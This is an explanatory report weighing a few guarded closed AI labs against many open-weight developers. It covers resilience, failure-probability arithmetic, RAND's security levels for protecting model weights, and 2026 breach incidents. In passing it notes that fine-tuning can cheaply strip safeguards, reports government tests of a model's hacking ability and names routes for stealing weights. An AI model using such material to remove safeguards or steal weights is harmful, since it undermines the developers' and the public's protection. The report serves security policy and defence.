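# Few Closed AI Labs or Many Independent Developers: Which Is More Resilient?

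## What are the two arrangements, and what would make one more resilient?

A handful of companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and keep their best ones on their own servers. Other developers, most of them Chinese, publish somewhat less advanced models for anyone to download. People who worry about how AI could go wrong disagree about which arrangement is safer to depend on. Some want a few organizations to hold the strongest models under tight security. Others want many independent developers, so that no single theft, rogue employee, government order or mistake can disable or corrupt every developer's models at once.

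Much of the dispute is about who has access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and customers send requests over the internet, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Nobody can recall them once copies are in circulation. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because many developers who release weights keep back the training data or code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Outsiders can still fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on new data. Fine-tuning can cheaply remove the developer's safeguards, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident.

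### The frontier in December 2026

Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, so few developers lead. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it marks both figures as speculative. Both models came out in the summer of 2025. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released with open weights in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly 1/86 as much as Grok 4 and 1/11 as much as GPT-5, yet the three models score within three points of one another on Epoch's combined capability index.

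If those estimates are roughly right, reaching a level of ability first costs far more than reaching it half a year later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, attributes much of the catching-up to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Cheaper hardware and better training methods also help. But the followers still need many chips. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen surveyed alternatives for the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026 and found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, while working alternatives exist at every other layer.

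On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led engineer Sebastian Raschka's ranking with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, with 337, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days between its release and that of the earliest closed model that had already scored as well. The lag was 64 days for K3.1 Pro and is between two and six months for most open-weight models. After release, the lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

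Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models four months behind closed ones overall in May 2026, but six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a gap of about eight months for one leading Chinese model. A fair summary is two to eight months, depending on the model and the skill. All these comparisons leave out any models the closed labs have built but not released.

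Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, made this gap a political question. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Until then, American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 then ranked first in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), ahead of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It did much worse elsewhere. On the hardest tier of an expert mathematics test, it scored about 39 percent, while the best closed models score close to 90, as The Decoder reported.

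CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested K3's hacking ability before the weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 attempts, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running the attacker's own code on the target. The best closed models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten tries. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

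K3 showed that a company outside the leading American labs, under a different government, could give away a model close to the frontier in some skills and well short of it in others. Cloud companies, large firms and governments can run the model, but most people who download it cannot. The weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up that Mozilla lists for serving them calls for 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

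Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, this time after removing cybersecurity data from the training. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that, according to the company, the released version solved 81 percent of a set of hard hacking problems, modestly fewer than the 90.5 percent solved by an unrestricted version. On ExploitBench, a public test, government testers had given K3 a score of 32 percent in July. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, according to a table reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The two test set-ups may differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

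### Four questions inside one

In this debate, concentration means that one or a few developers hold the most capable models. Distribution means that many developers who do not answer to one another hold comparable ones. People tend to use both words to refer to four separate things: how many developers there are, whether they publish their weights, how many different models society relies on, and how many governments have power over the developers.

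More developers are near the front than talk of "three labs" suggests. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, Nathan Lambert ranks eight by the quality of their best model. Five are American and three are Chinese, including Moonshot in third place. Openness is a separate question from the number of developers. In *Plural AI*, the technologist Naam (2026) regards competition among several closed labs as much safer than a single lab, and open weights as a further gain.

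Users may depend on only a few models even when there are many developers. A thousand companies running copies of one open-weight model share its flaws, a condition security researchers call monoculture. Both closed and open models are in use in 2026. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that 73 percent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57 percent had adopted open models, while the five busiest models in June on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were all open-weight. These figures come from a survey and one marketplace, and they do not measure how many users could switch quickly if their usual model failed.

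Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to US government control. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The US government cannot shut down a capable developer in another country, or restrain it. Customers have noticed that such developers are beyond the reach of a US shutdown. Unpredictable American decisions about access have helped Chinese open-weight models spread, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

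| Case | Independent developers | Weights | Models in wide use | Governments with power over the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three closed labs in one country | Three | Closed | About three families | One |
| One national project | One | Closed | One | One |
| A world of open weights | Few or many | Open | Anything from one to many | Usually several, none able to recall copies |
| Late 2026 | About eight near the front | Leaders closed, best Chinese models open | Several families of each kind | Chiefly two |

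An arrangement can be spread out against one danger and concentrated against another. Three closed American labs are separate targets for a thief, but a single order from the US government can reach all of them. Open weights do not guarantee variety, since developers may all choose the same model.

### What resilience means

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan centre their approach to AI policy on resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use Marchant and Stevens's definition of resilience, "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient system may change under pressure but keeps its core functions. Marchant and Stevens list resilience as one of four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution try to address risks before the technology is in use, while liability and resilience deal with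 harm afterwards, although much of resilience involves preparing in advance.

Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish shocks from harms. A shock is a sudden change, such as the theft of a closed model's weights, the release of an open-weight model or a jump in what attackers can do. It may or may not hurt anyone. Resilience, in their account, means reducing both the likelihood and the severity of harm after a shock.

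Strictly, that definition excludes preventing the shock. A comparison of the two arrangements still has to include prevention, because the case for a few guarded labs rests largely on it. The comparison therefore covers how well each arrangement prevents a failure, limits its damage and recovers from it. In the case of model theft, prevention includes locks, monitoring and staff vetting. Well-patched software and controls on dangerous biological materials limit what a thief can do with the weights. Recovery means closing the breach, repairing the damage and restoring services.

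Which arrangement is more resilient depends on the shock. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, its developer can fix or withdraw it for every customer at once. But if the developer goes bankrupt or is ordered to shut down, every customer loses the model together. The developer is what engineers call a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone brings down the whole system. Nobody can take back open weights, so users keep their copies whatever happens to the developer, but criminals also keep theirs after the developer discovers a flaw. In its July 2026 study of open-weight models, AISI counted it as a benefit that no provider can change or shut down such a model, but also warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

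### Who argues for what

Naam makes the fullest recent case for distribution. He sees AI as an information technology like the printing press and the internet, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He considers concentrated power the greatest danger, partly because those who hold it have always found reasons to keep new tools from everyone else. He argues that wide access lets defenders everywhere secure their own systems, and that independent developers can use their models to check one another's. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued for open development to keep a few companies from controlling AI. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, signed The ATOM Project, a call for stronger American open models. Its case is based more on research and national competitiveness than on resilience.

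Those who favour a few guarded developers start from the fact that nobody can undo a release of model weights. With fewer labs, thieves have fewer targets and governments have fewer developers to watch. A closed lab can monitor use, refuse dangerous requests, cut off abusers and correct mistakes centrally, but it loses these powers once the weights are public. If some future model could help a small group cause a catastrophe, one careless release would be enough, however responsible the other developers were. Few people hold this view without qualification. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights once they have shown that the risks are manageable. Amodei, often described as the leading opponent of open weights, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that Anthropic has never sought a ban. His largest fear is that an authoritarian government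 might train a powerful model in secret and hand it to its army and police, a risk that has little to do with openness.

The two camps took public positions in July 2026, while officials in Washington were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. An open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July and had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined within days, though both keep their strongest models closed. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. The signatories and Anthropic all have a commercial interest in the outcome. Chip makers sell more when there are more models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out, and Anthropic makes its money from closed models.

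The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "a small number of single points of failure". They propose open weights as the remedy, but their complaint is partly that there are too few providers, and adding more closed providers would also address that part. Only open weights let outsiders examine the model itself and keep it running without its maker.

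Amodei published his reply on 27 July. He accepted much of the letter, including its points about cost, competition and customers' control, but rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to roll out even when everything goes well. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions case by case.

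Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose limiting powerful AI to a few actors, grant that open models would make a superintelligent system harder to contain if one appeared. Naam says he would change his mind if he came to believe that a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction.

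## How does the number of developers change the odds of failure?

Having three AI labs instead of one makes the theft of a dangerous model more likely and a total outage less likely, assuming the labs have models of similar strength and each is as likely to have a serious failure in a given year as a single lab would be. A thief needs the weights from only one of the three labs. Customers who can switch between labs lose service altogether only if all three go down.

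### One failure or all of them

Let p be the chance that a lab leaks its weights in a given year, and n the number of labs. Each lab avoids a leak with probability 1 − p. If leaks are independent, meaning that a leak at one lab doesn't change the chance of a leak at another, all n labs avoid one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three labs, each with a 10 percent chance of a leak, that is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. For eight labs, roughly the number near the frontier in 2026, it is 57 percent. The formula also fits the case where any one developer could publish dangerous weights by mistake, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

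If each of the three labs has a 10 percent chance of leaking, a single project is less likely to leak than at least one of the three only if its own chance is below 27.1 percent. The project could therefore be more than twice as likely to leak as any one lab and still do better. The threshold is just under 3 percent if each lab has a 1 percent chance of leaking, and about 66 percent if each has a 30 percent chance.

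A total outage happens only if every lab fails. If n labs fail independently, each with probability p, the chance of that is pⁿ. Three labs that each have a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year have a 0.1 percent chance of all failing that year, or once in a thousand years on average. Engineers call this a parallel system, which the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* describes as one that keeps working as long as one component does. A single project would need a 0.1 percent annual chance of failure to match the three labs.

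A single project with a failure chance between 0.1 and 27.1 percent is better than the three labs at preventing leaks but worse at preventing a total outage. Someone who mainly fears theft and someone who mainly fears outages can therefore both be right to reach opposite conclusions about the same labs. Real labs would have a different p for each kind of failure, which would change only the ends of the range.

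Many failures fall between these extremes. For example, two of three labs might have enough capacity to serve all the customers, but one alone might not. Service then breaks down when at least two labs fail. In general, the chance that at least k of n labs fail is the sum, for every r from k up to n, of C(n, r) × pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to pick r labs out of n. With three labs and p = 0.1, the chance that at least two fail is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent. The same figure applies if the labs check one another's models for hidden flaws and act on a majority verdict, because two corrupted labs could outvote the honest one.

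Redundancy, the use of spares that can take over, appears to greatly reduce the odds of failure in this kind of calculation. Lecture notes from Auburn University describe a system with seven units, each 97.5 percent reliable, that needs any three of them to work. It fails about twice in ten million tries. Such figures are not a realistic expectation for AI labs, because the calculation assumes that the units fail independently.

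### Failures with a shared cause

Labs run on similar chips and software, and several answer to the same government, so a single event could disable more than one of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to account for it is the beta-factor model, one of several methods in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). In this model, a fraction β of each component's chance of failure comes from causes that disable every component together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect only that component.

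If a tenth of each lab's failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), there is a 1 percent chance of an event that takes out all three labs (a tenth of 10 percent), and each lab has a 9 percent chance of failing by itself. The chance that all three fail separately is about 0.07 percent. Together these give a 1.07 percent chance that all three fail, more than ten times the figure for independent labs.

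| Arrangement | At least one fails | At least two fail | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 10% | – | 10% |
| Three labs, independent | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three labs, a tenth of failures shared | about 25% | about 3.3% | about 1.1% |
| Eight labs, independent | 57% | about 19% | one in 100 million |
| Eight labs, a tenth of failures shared | about 53% | about 17% | about 1% |

Adding labs does little to prevent failures from a shared cause. With β at 0.1, a second lab cuts the chance of total failure from 10 percent to about 1.8 percent, a third to 1.07 percent, and a fourth only to just over 1 percent. More labs cannot lower it below β × p, which is 1 percent here. Past the third lab, total failure becomes much less likely only if the labs have less in common or each becomes more reliable. Each extra lab also raises the chance of a leak.

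The beta-factor model is crude because it leaves out causes that affect some components but not others. The NRC handbook describes a fuller version, with a second parameter for how far a shared failure spreads. If half of each lab's shared failures reach only one other lab and half reach both, the chance that all three fail is about 0.64 percent, which is lower than 1.07 percent but still six times the independent figure. A reliability analysis in a database run by NIST, the US standards institute, cites earlier results for the protection system of a typical nuclear plant, where failures common to all the backup channels were orders of magnitude more likely than separate failures coinciding by chance.

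Shared causes slightly strengthen the case for several labs when it comes to leaks, because failures then tend to happen together, leaving fewer years in which at least one lab leaks. If every failure had a shared cause, three labs would have the same risks as one, with a 10 percent chance of a leak and a 10 percent chance of total failure.

Whether thefts at different labs tend to occur together depends on who the thieves are. Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that guards who reliably defeat three well-armed attackers may have no chance against ten. A lab's p likewise depends on the attacker as well as the lab. If the main danger is one intelligence service that could break into any of the labs, having three labs instead of one adds little risk, because the service would succeed against a single lab too. If the danger comes from many weaker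 attackers acting separately, the 27.1 percent figure is closer to the truth.

### What happens to p when labs merge

So far p has stayed the same whatever the number of labs, which is unrealistic. A merged project would have more money, more staff and probably more government help than any of the labs it replaced, and it would also be a more valuable target for theft. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines these effects for a merger of all Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could draw on the government's best protection. But it might provoke stronger and earlier attacks, before its defences were ready. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, increase with the size of a project rather than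 the number of projects, so one very large project could have more of them than several small ones combined.

Forethought concludes that the effect of a merger on model theft is unclear. A merged lab would be harder to steal from, which would shut out many criminals and smaller states and so probably limit how widely dangerous models spread. But China has the means to steal models and would have even more reason to try, so it might be no less likely to succeed. Forethought also notes that the US government could provide or require strong security at several labs. In that case, the merger's security benefit would be limited to any protection the separate labs could not have had.

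Hal Varian's 2004 paper *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a contest between a defender and an attacker, comparing each side's cost of effort with the value of winning. If effort is cheaper relative to the prize for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If it is cheaper for the attacker, the defender has to make the maximum effort and still faces attack. Merging three labs might triple both what the defender stands to lose and what the attacker stands to gain. If the cost of effort stayed the same, neither side would gain an edge. The merger helps only if it makes protection cheaper, for example through access to government expertise, or raises the stakes more for the defender than for the attacker.

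Adding protectors can also change how well each one works. Stanford's Scott Sagan warned in 2004, in *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. A new guard might be a traitor, guards might make less effort because they expect colleagues to step in, and managers might take bigger risks because they feel safer. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated these three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two, including the first, in which a single fault defeats the whole force. Cheng (2005) showed in *Redundancy and Reliability* that reduced effort alone can make a system with more backups less reliable.

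Bunn's reply to Sagan shows that the best number of guards depends heavily on the assumed figures. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and every additional guard takes 15 percentage points off each guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumes that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 5 percent of its current level. The force then quickly becomes almost 100 percent effective and stays there well past fifteen guards. More guards also make it possible to require two people for every critical task, which protects against traitors. Bunn concludes that nobody can work out the right number from first principles and recommends measuring it in mock attacks. Labs differ from guards in that a traitor at one lab does not automatically have access to the others. But Bunn's advice to measure still applies, and mock attacks on AI labs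 are feasible.

### Who pays for protection

Most of Varian's paper is about how much effort people put into protecting something they share. It compares three cases, using city walls as the example. In the total-effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when all the citizens build one wall together. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the least effort anyone makes, because the enemy will come over the lowest stretch of the wall. In the best-shot case, it depends only on the highest of several walls.

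Published safety research is a reasonable AI example of total effort, since any lab can use what the others find. Varian shows that labs left to themselves would produce too little of it. Each lab stops when another dollar of research is worth less than a dollar to that lab, even though it might be worth three dollars to several labs combined. In the simplest version of the model, only the lab that gains most relative to its costs contributes, and the others use its research without adding any. If the labs are identical, adding more of them raises the ideal amount of research but doesn't change the total they produce.

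Theft of comparable models is closer to the weakest-link case. A thief can go to the least protected lab, so the others have no reason to spend far more on protection than the most careless one. Varian finds that in this case the lab with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of safety for everyone. When labs differ, safety falls as the group grows, because a larger group is likely to include a more careless lab. If all the labs are alike, their number makes no difference and they spend the right amount.

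That last result differs from the 27.1 percent figure, in which three equally careful labs leak more often than one, because Varian's model has a single probability of failure, which the lowest effort determines, while the earlier formula gives each lab its own chance of a leak. Both effects are plausible for AI labs. A larger group has more chances for something to go wrong, and its least careful member is probably less careful than a smaller group's.

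Continuity of service fits the best-shot case, since customers who can switch need only one lab to keep running. A fix for a dangerous flaw can also fit, if one team finds it and everyone else can copy it. Varian gets the same result here as for total effort, with one lab doing the work and the rest relying on it. That reliance weakens the protection that extra labs are supposed to provide. If one lab keeps its chance of failure at 10 percent while two others let theirs rise to 50 percent, all three fail 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent if all three stay at 10 percent. With the same figures, the chance of at least one leak rises to 77.5 percent.

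Varian's calculations count only losses to those who make the effort. If a stolen model harmed the public more than the lab that lost it, even identical labs would spend too little on preventing theft. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about AI safety in general, because developers pay the full cost of precautions while others get much of the benefit. It adds that governments are also tempted to rely on one another. A single project would have no other Western lab to rely on, but it would still have too little reason to consider harm to outsiders.

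The remedies also differ. When reliability depends on total effort, Varian shows that it is enough to fine the party that can prevent failure most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. When reliability depends on the weakest link, such a fine does not always work, because every party has to take care. Negligence is the better rule in that case. A court sets a required level of care and makes anyone who fell short of it pay. For AI, this favours a minimum security standard for every lab with a dangerous model over a large penalty for whichever lab has a leak.

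Competition affects how fast labs move as well as how much they protect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each gains from finishing first. Gan assumes that the racing labs take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, figures borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the labs all followed a common rule on how much computing to devote to research, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 percent. Only this contrast between racing and the common rule is a result of the model.

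In this model, labs race harder when there are more of them, even if the total danger at any given pace stays fixed. If each additional lab brings its own danger, some labs may put less into research, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. That supports having fewer labs, or at least a binding rule for all of them, since one lab slowing down alone achieves much less. The model also supports openness, because if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual releases come late, leave things out and can be read by foreign rivals, so their effect would be weaker.

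### How often and how badly

A failure at a single large project may be worse than a failure at one of several smaller labs, so the comparison depends on severity as well as frequency. Suppose each of the three labs serves a third of all customers and has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. On average, 10 percent of customers lose service each year, the same as if one lab with a 10 percent chance of failing served them all. Splitting customers among three labs makes partial outages more common and complete ones much rarer. This is an improvement if losing every provider is more than three times as bad as losing one, as it probably would be for hospitals or power companies that could otherwise switch. If the damage is proportional to the number of customers affected, the split makes no difference on average.

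The damage from a leak depends on how much the thief gains over what is already free to download. Open-weight models are only months behind, so stealing a released closed model mostly gives the thief a short head start. An unreleased model would be worth more, and a merged project's model might be too, if pooling the labs' computing put it further ahead. Suppose only the first leak matters, because later ones give thieves little they do not already have. The three labs' expected loss, which is the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it does, is then 27.1 percent of the damage from one lab's leak. A single project with a 10 percent chance of leaking has a lower expected loss as long as its leak does less than 2.7 times as much damage as one lab's.

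Expected loss is a poor guide to irreversible harms. A country can live with an outage every few years if it recovers each time, but a permanent loss should be judged by the chance that it ever happens. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines catastrophe as the irreversible loss of human control over AI and adds up the hazard over time. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe in a given month if it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to H = 0.12 over a year, so the chance of catastrophe in that year is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, or about 11 percent. Hazards from independent labs add up in the same way, so three labs with that hazard each would have a combined H of 0.36 and a chance of about 30 percent.

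Small annual risks become large over longer periods. A single lab with a 10 percent chance of leaking each year has a 41 percent chance of at least one leak in five years. With three such labs, operating independently, the chance of at least one leak is 79 percent. Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) reports Sagan's similar observation that an employee betraying an organization is unlikely on any given day but likely in the long run. To keep the chance of an irreversible leak below 10 percent over ten years, a single project would need an annual risk of about 1 percent, and each of three labs would need about 0.35 percent. These figures assume that the danger stays constant. If defences improve or the dangerous period is short, the requirement is less strict.

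Three quantities have to be estimated from evidence because the arithmetic can't supply them. The first is how likely a merged project is to fail compared with each independent lab, for each kind of attacker. The second is how strongly the labs' failures are correlated, which largely determines how much protection the extra labs provide. The third is how severe a failure would be, including whether anyone could repair the damage.

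## Is one guarded lab harder to steal from than several?

One heavily guarded lab would probably be harder for criminals and smaller states to steal from than three separate ones, though perhaps not for China. The difficulty also depends on what the thief wants. A model's weights are a very large file, which a lab can lock inside a few buildings, but the methods behind the model are valuable, quick to describe and known to hundreds of employees.

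### Five levels of protection

Most discussions of AI theft use a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which the think tank RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest attacker a lab could probably stop. The table is based on the summary in Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario.

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Attacker's budget | Time and people |
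|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | A year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years, about 1,000 people |

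Even the higher levels leave some risk. Dean counts a lab as having reached a level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping a two-month attempt by the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop. If a lab faced six such attempts in a row over a year, each with an independent 5 percent chance of success, it would have about a 26 percent chance of losing its weights.

RAND's report lists 38 ways to steal model weights. An attacker might run malicious code on the lab's machines, steal passwords or find a flaw in the software that controls access. They could also bypass the lab's computer defences by tampering with equipment before delivery, breaking into a building, or bribing or threatening staff. Since an attacker needs only one route, a lab with excellent software security but careless hiring is still easy to steal from.

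A thief may not need a model's weights if they can steal the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to cover this kind of theft, with five matching levels and 44 attack vectors. A stolen technique can be very valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The experts consulted for the study rated recruiting or deceiving people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Employees can also give techniques away by accident, in a conference talk or a conversation with friends.

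Stealing weights and stealing training methods call for different defences. Weights are an enormous file, so a lab can slow their theft over a network by limiting how fast data leaves the building. Kimi K3's weights, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about 18 days to copy out at one megabyte per second and about a year at 50 kilobytes per second. But even at the slower speed, a thief could send a kilobyte of notes on a new training method in a fiftieth of a second, and an employee could remember the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, where each person knows only the part of the work they need.

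### What the highest level would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of a standard for SL5, the top level, in March 2026. The security chiefs of OpenAI and several other technology companies contributed, along with Anthropic's deputy security chief. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes.

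Under the draft, a lab would develop and run its most dangerous models on a network with no connection to the internet. The weights would stay in enclaves, which are separate parts of that network, each within a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code could run there, so researchers could not work with the model by writing code interactively. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave, which should stop a thief from removing the weights even if every other defence failed.

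The buildings would resemble those that intelligence agencies use for secret work. They would have shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices, and interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present and would escort everyone else, including vendors. Two people would have to approve important operations on the weights. The lab would also screen all incoming data, because an attacker could hide instructions or harmful examples in it.

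Some of the measures in the draft are not yet possible. Current AI chips lack several of its hardware protections, and nobody can reliably detect malicious training data made by a sophisticated attacker. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They leave open whether any long-distance connection can be secure against a leading state. If none can, a lab would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

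The draft gives no figure for lost productivity, but researchers would have to wait for approval to run code near the weights, travel to secure buildings and share less with colleagues. Thiergart warned in a 2025 talk (*Security*) that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". US clearances take too long for the industry, many technical staff are not US citizens, and few leading engineers would move to a remote data centre. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more over methods than over weights, because protecting methods means restricting ordinary conversations, travel and documents.

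Selling access to a model also conflicts with keeping it off the internet. Thiergart was unsure whether a lab could keep serving a model at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly addresses this by proposing buildings that only run finished models and use devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND thinks these could be built with existing technology, but their limited connections and fixed software suit national security and emergency services better than a product with a billion users. The strongest protection is therefore most practical for an unreleased model that a lab uses for its own research. The draft standard is written mainly for this case, since a model that can automate AI research would be worth more to a rival state than a chatbot.

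### Where the labs stand

Labs do not publish their security level, so the available estimates are outsiders' judgements. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 for weights, mainly because about 1,000 employees at such a lab might work with the weights. Dean thought Google might be at SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3. Thiergart also thought that a few might have begun work on SL4 and that some were much further behind.

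In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with some SL4 measures, including allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing data. However, Anthropic enforced the data limits through its network, and SL4 requires enforcing them in hardware. None of the three estimates is based on a published inspection, but according to all three, no leading lab was close to stopping theft by a determined state.

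Labs have since slowed down to improve security. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking (Rodriguez 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and begun replacing outside software with its own. These delays are the closest public measure of how much time better security takes, though both labs also used the time for other safety work.

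Reaching SL5 would take time even with more money. Security professionals polled at workshops for Dean's forecast largely agreed that companies would need government help and more than six months. Dean's scenario allows about a year to go from SL3 to SL5 with top-priority government support. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national effort. The government could support several labs in such an effort without merging them.

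### What thieves and intruders have reached

In April 2026, Anthropic began a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to help defenders find software flaws. On the same day, an unauthorised group got into the model through an outside contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the group could use the model but mentions no theft of the weights, so the group would lose the model once Anthropic cut off its access.

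Anthropic had made two mistakes of its own in March, before the contractor breach. A misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In an earlier case that involved a lab's methods more directly, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

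In October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business systems under a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Its researchers had spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Their AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, internal messages, and contact and account details for some customers and partners. They did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

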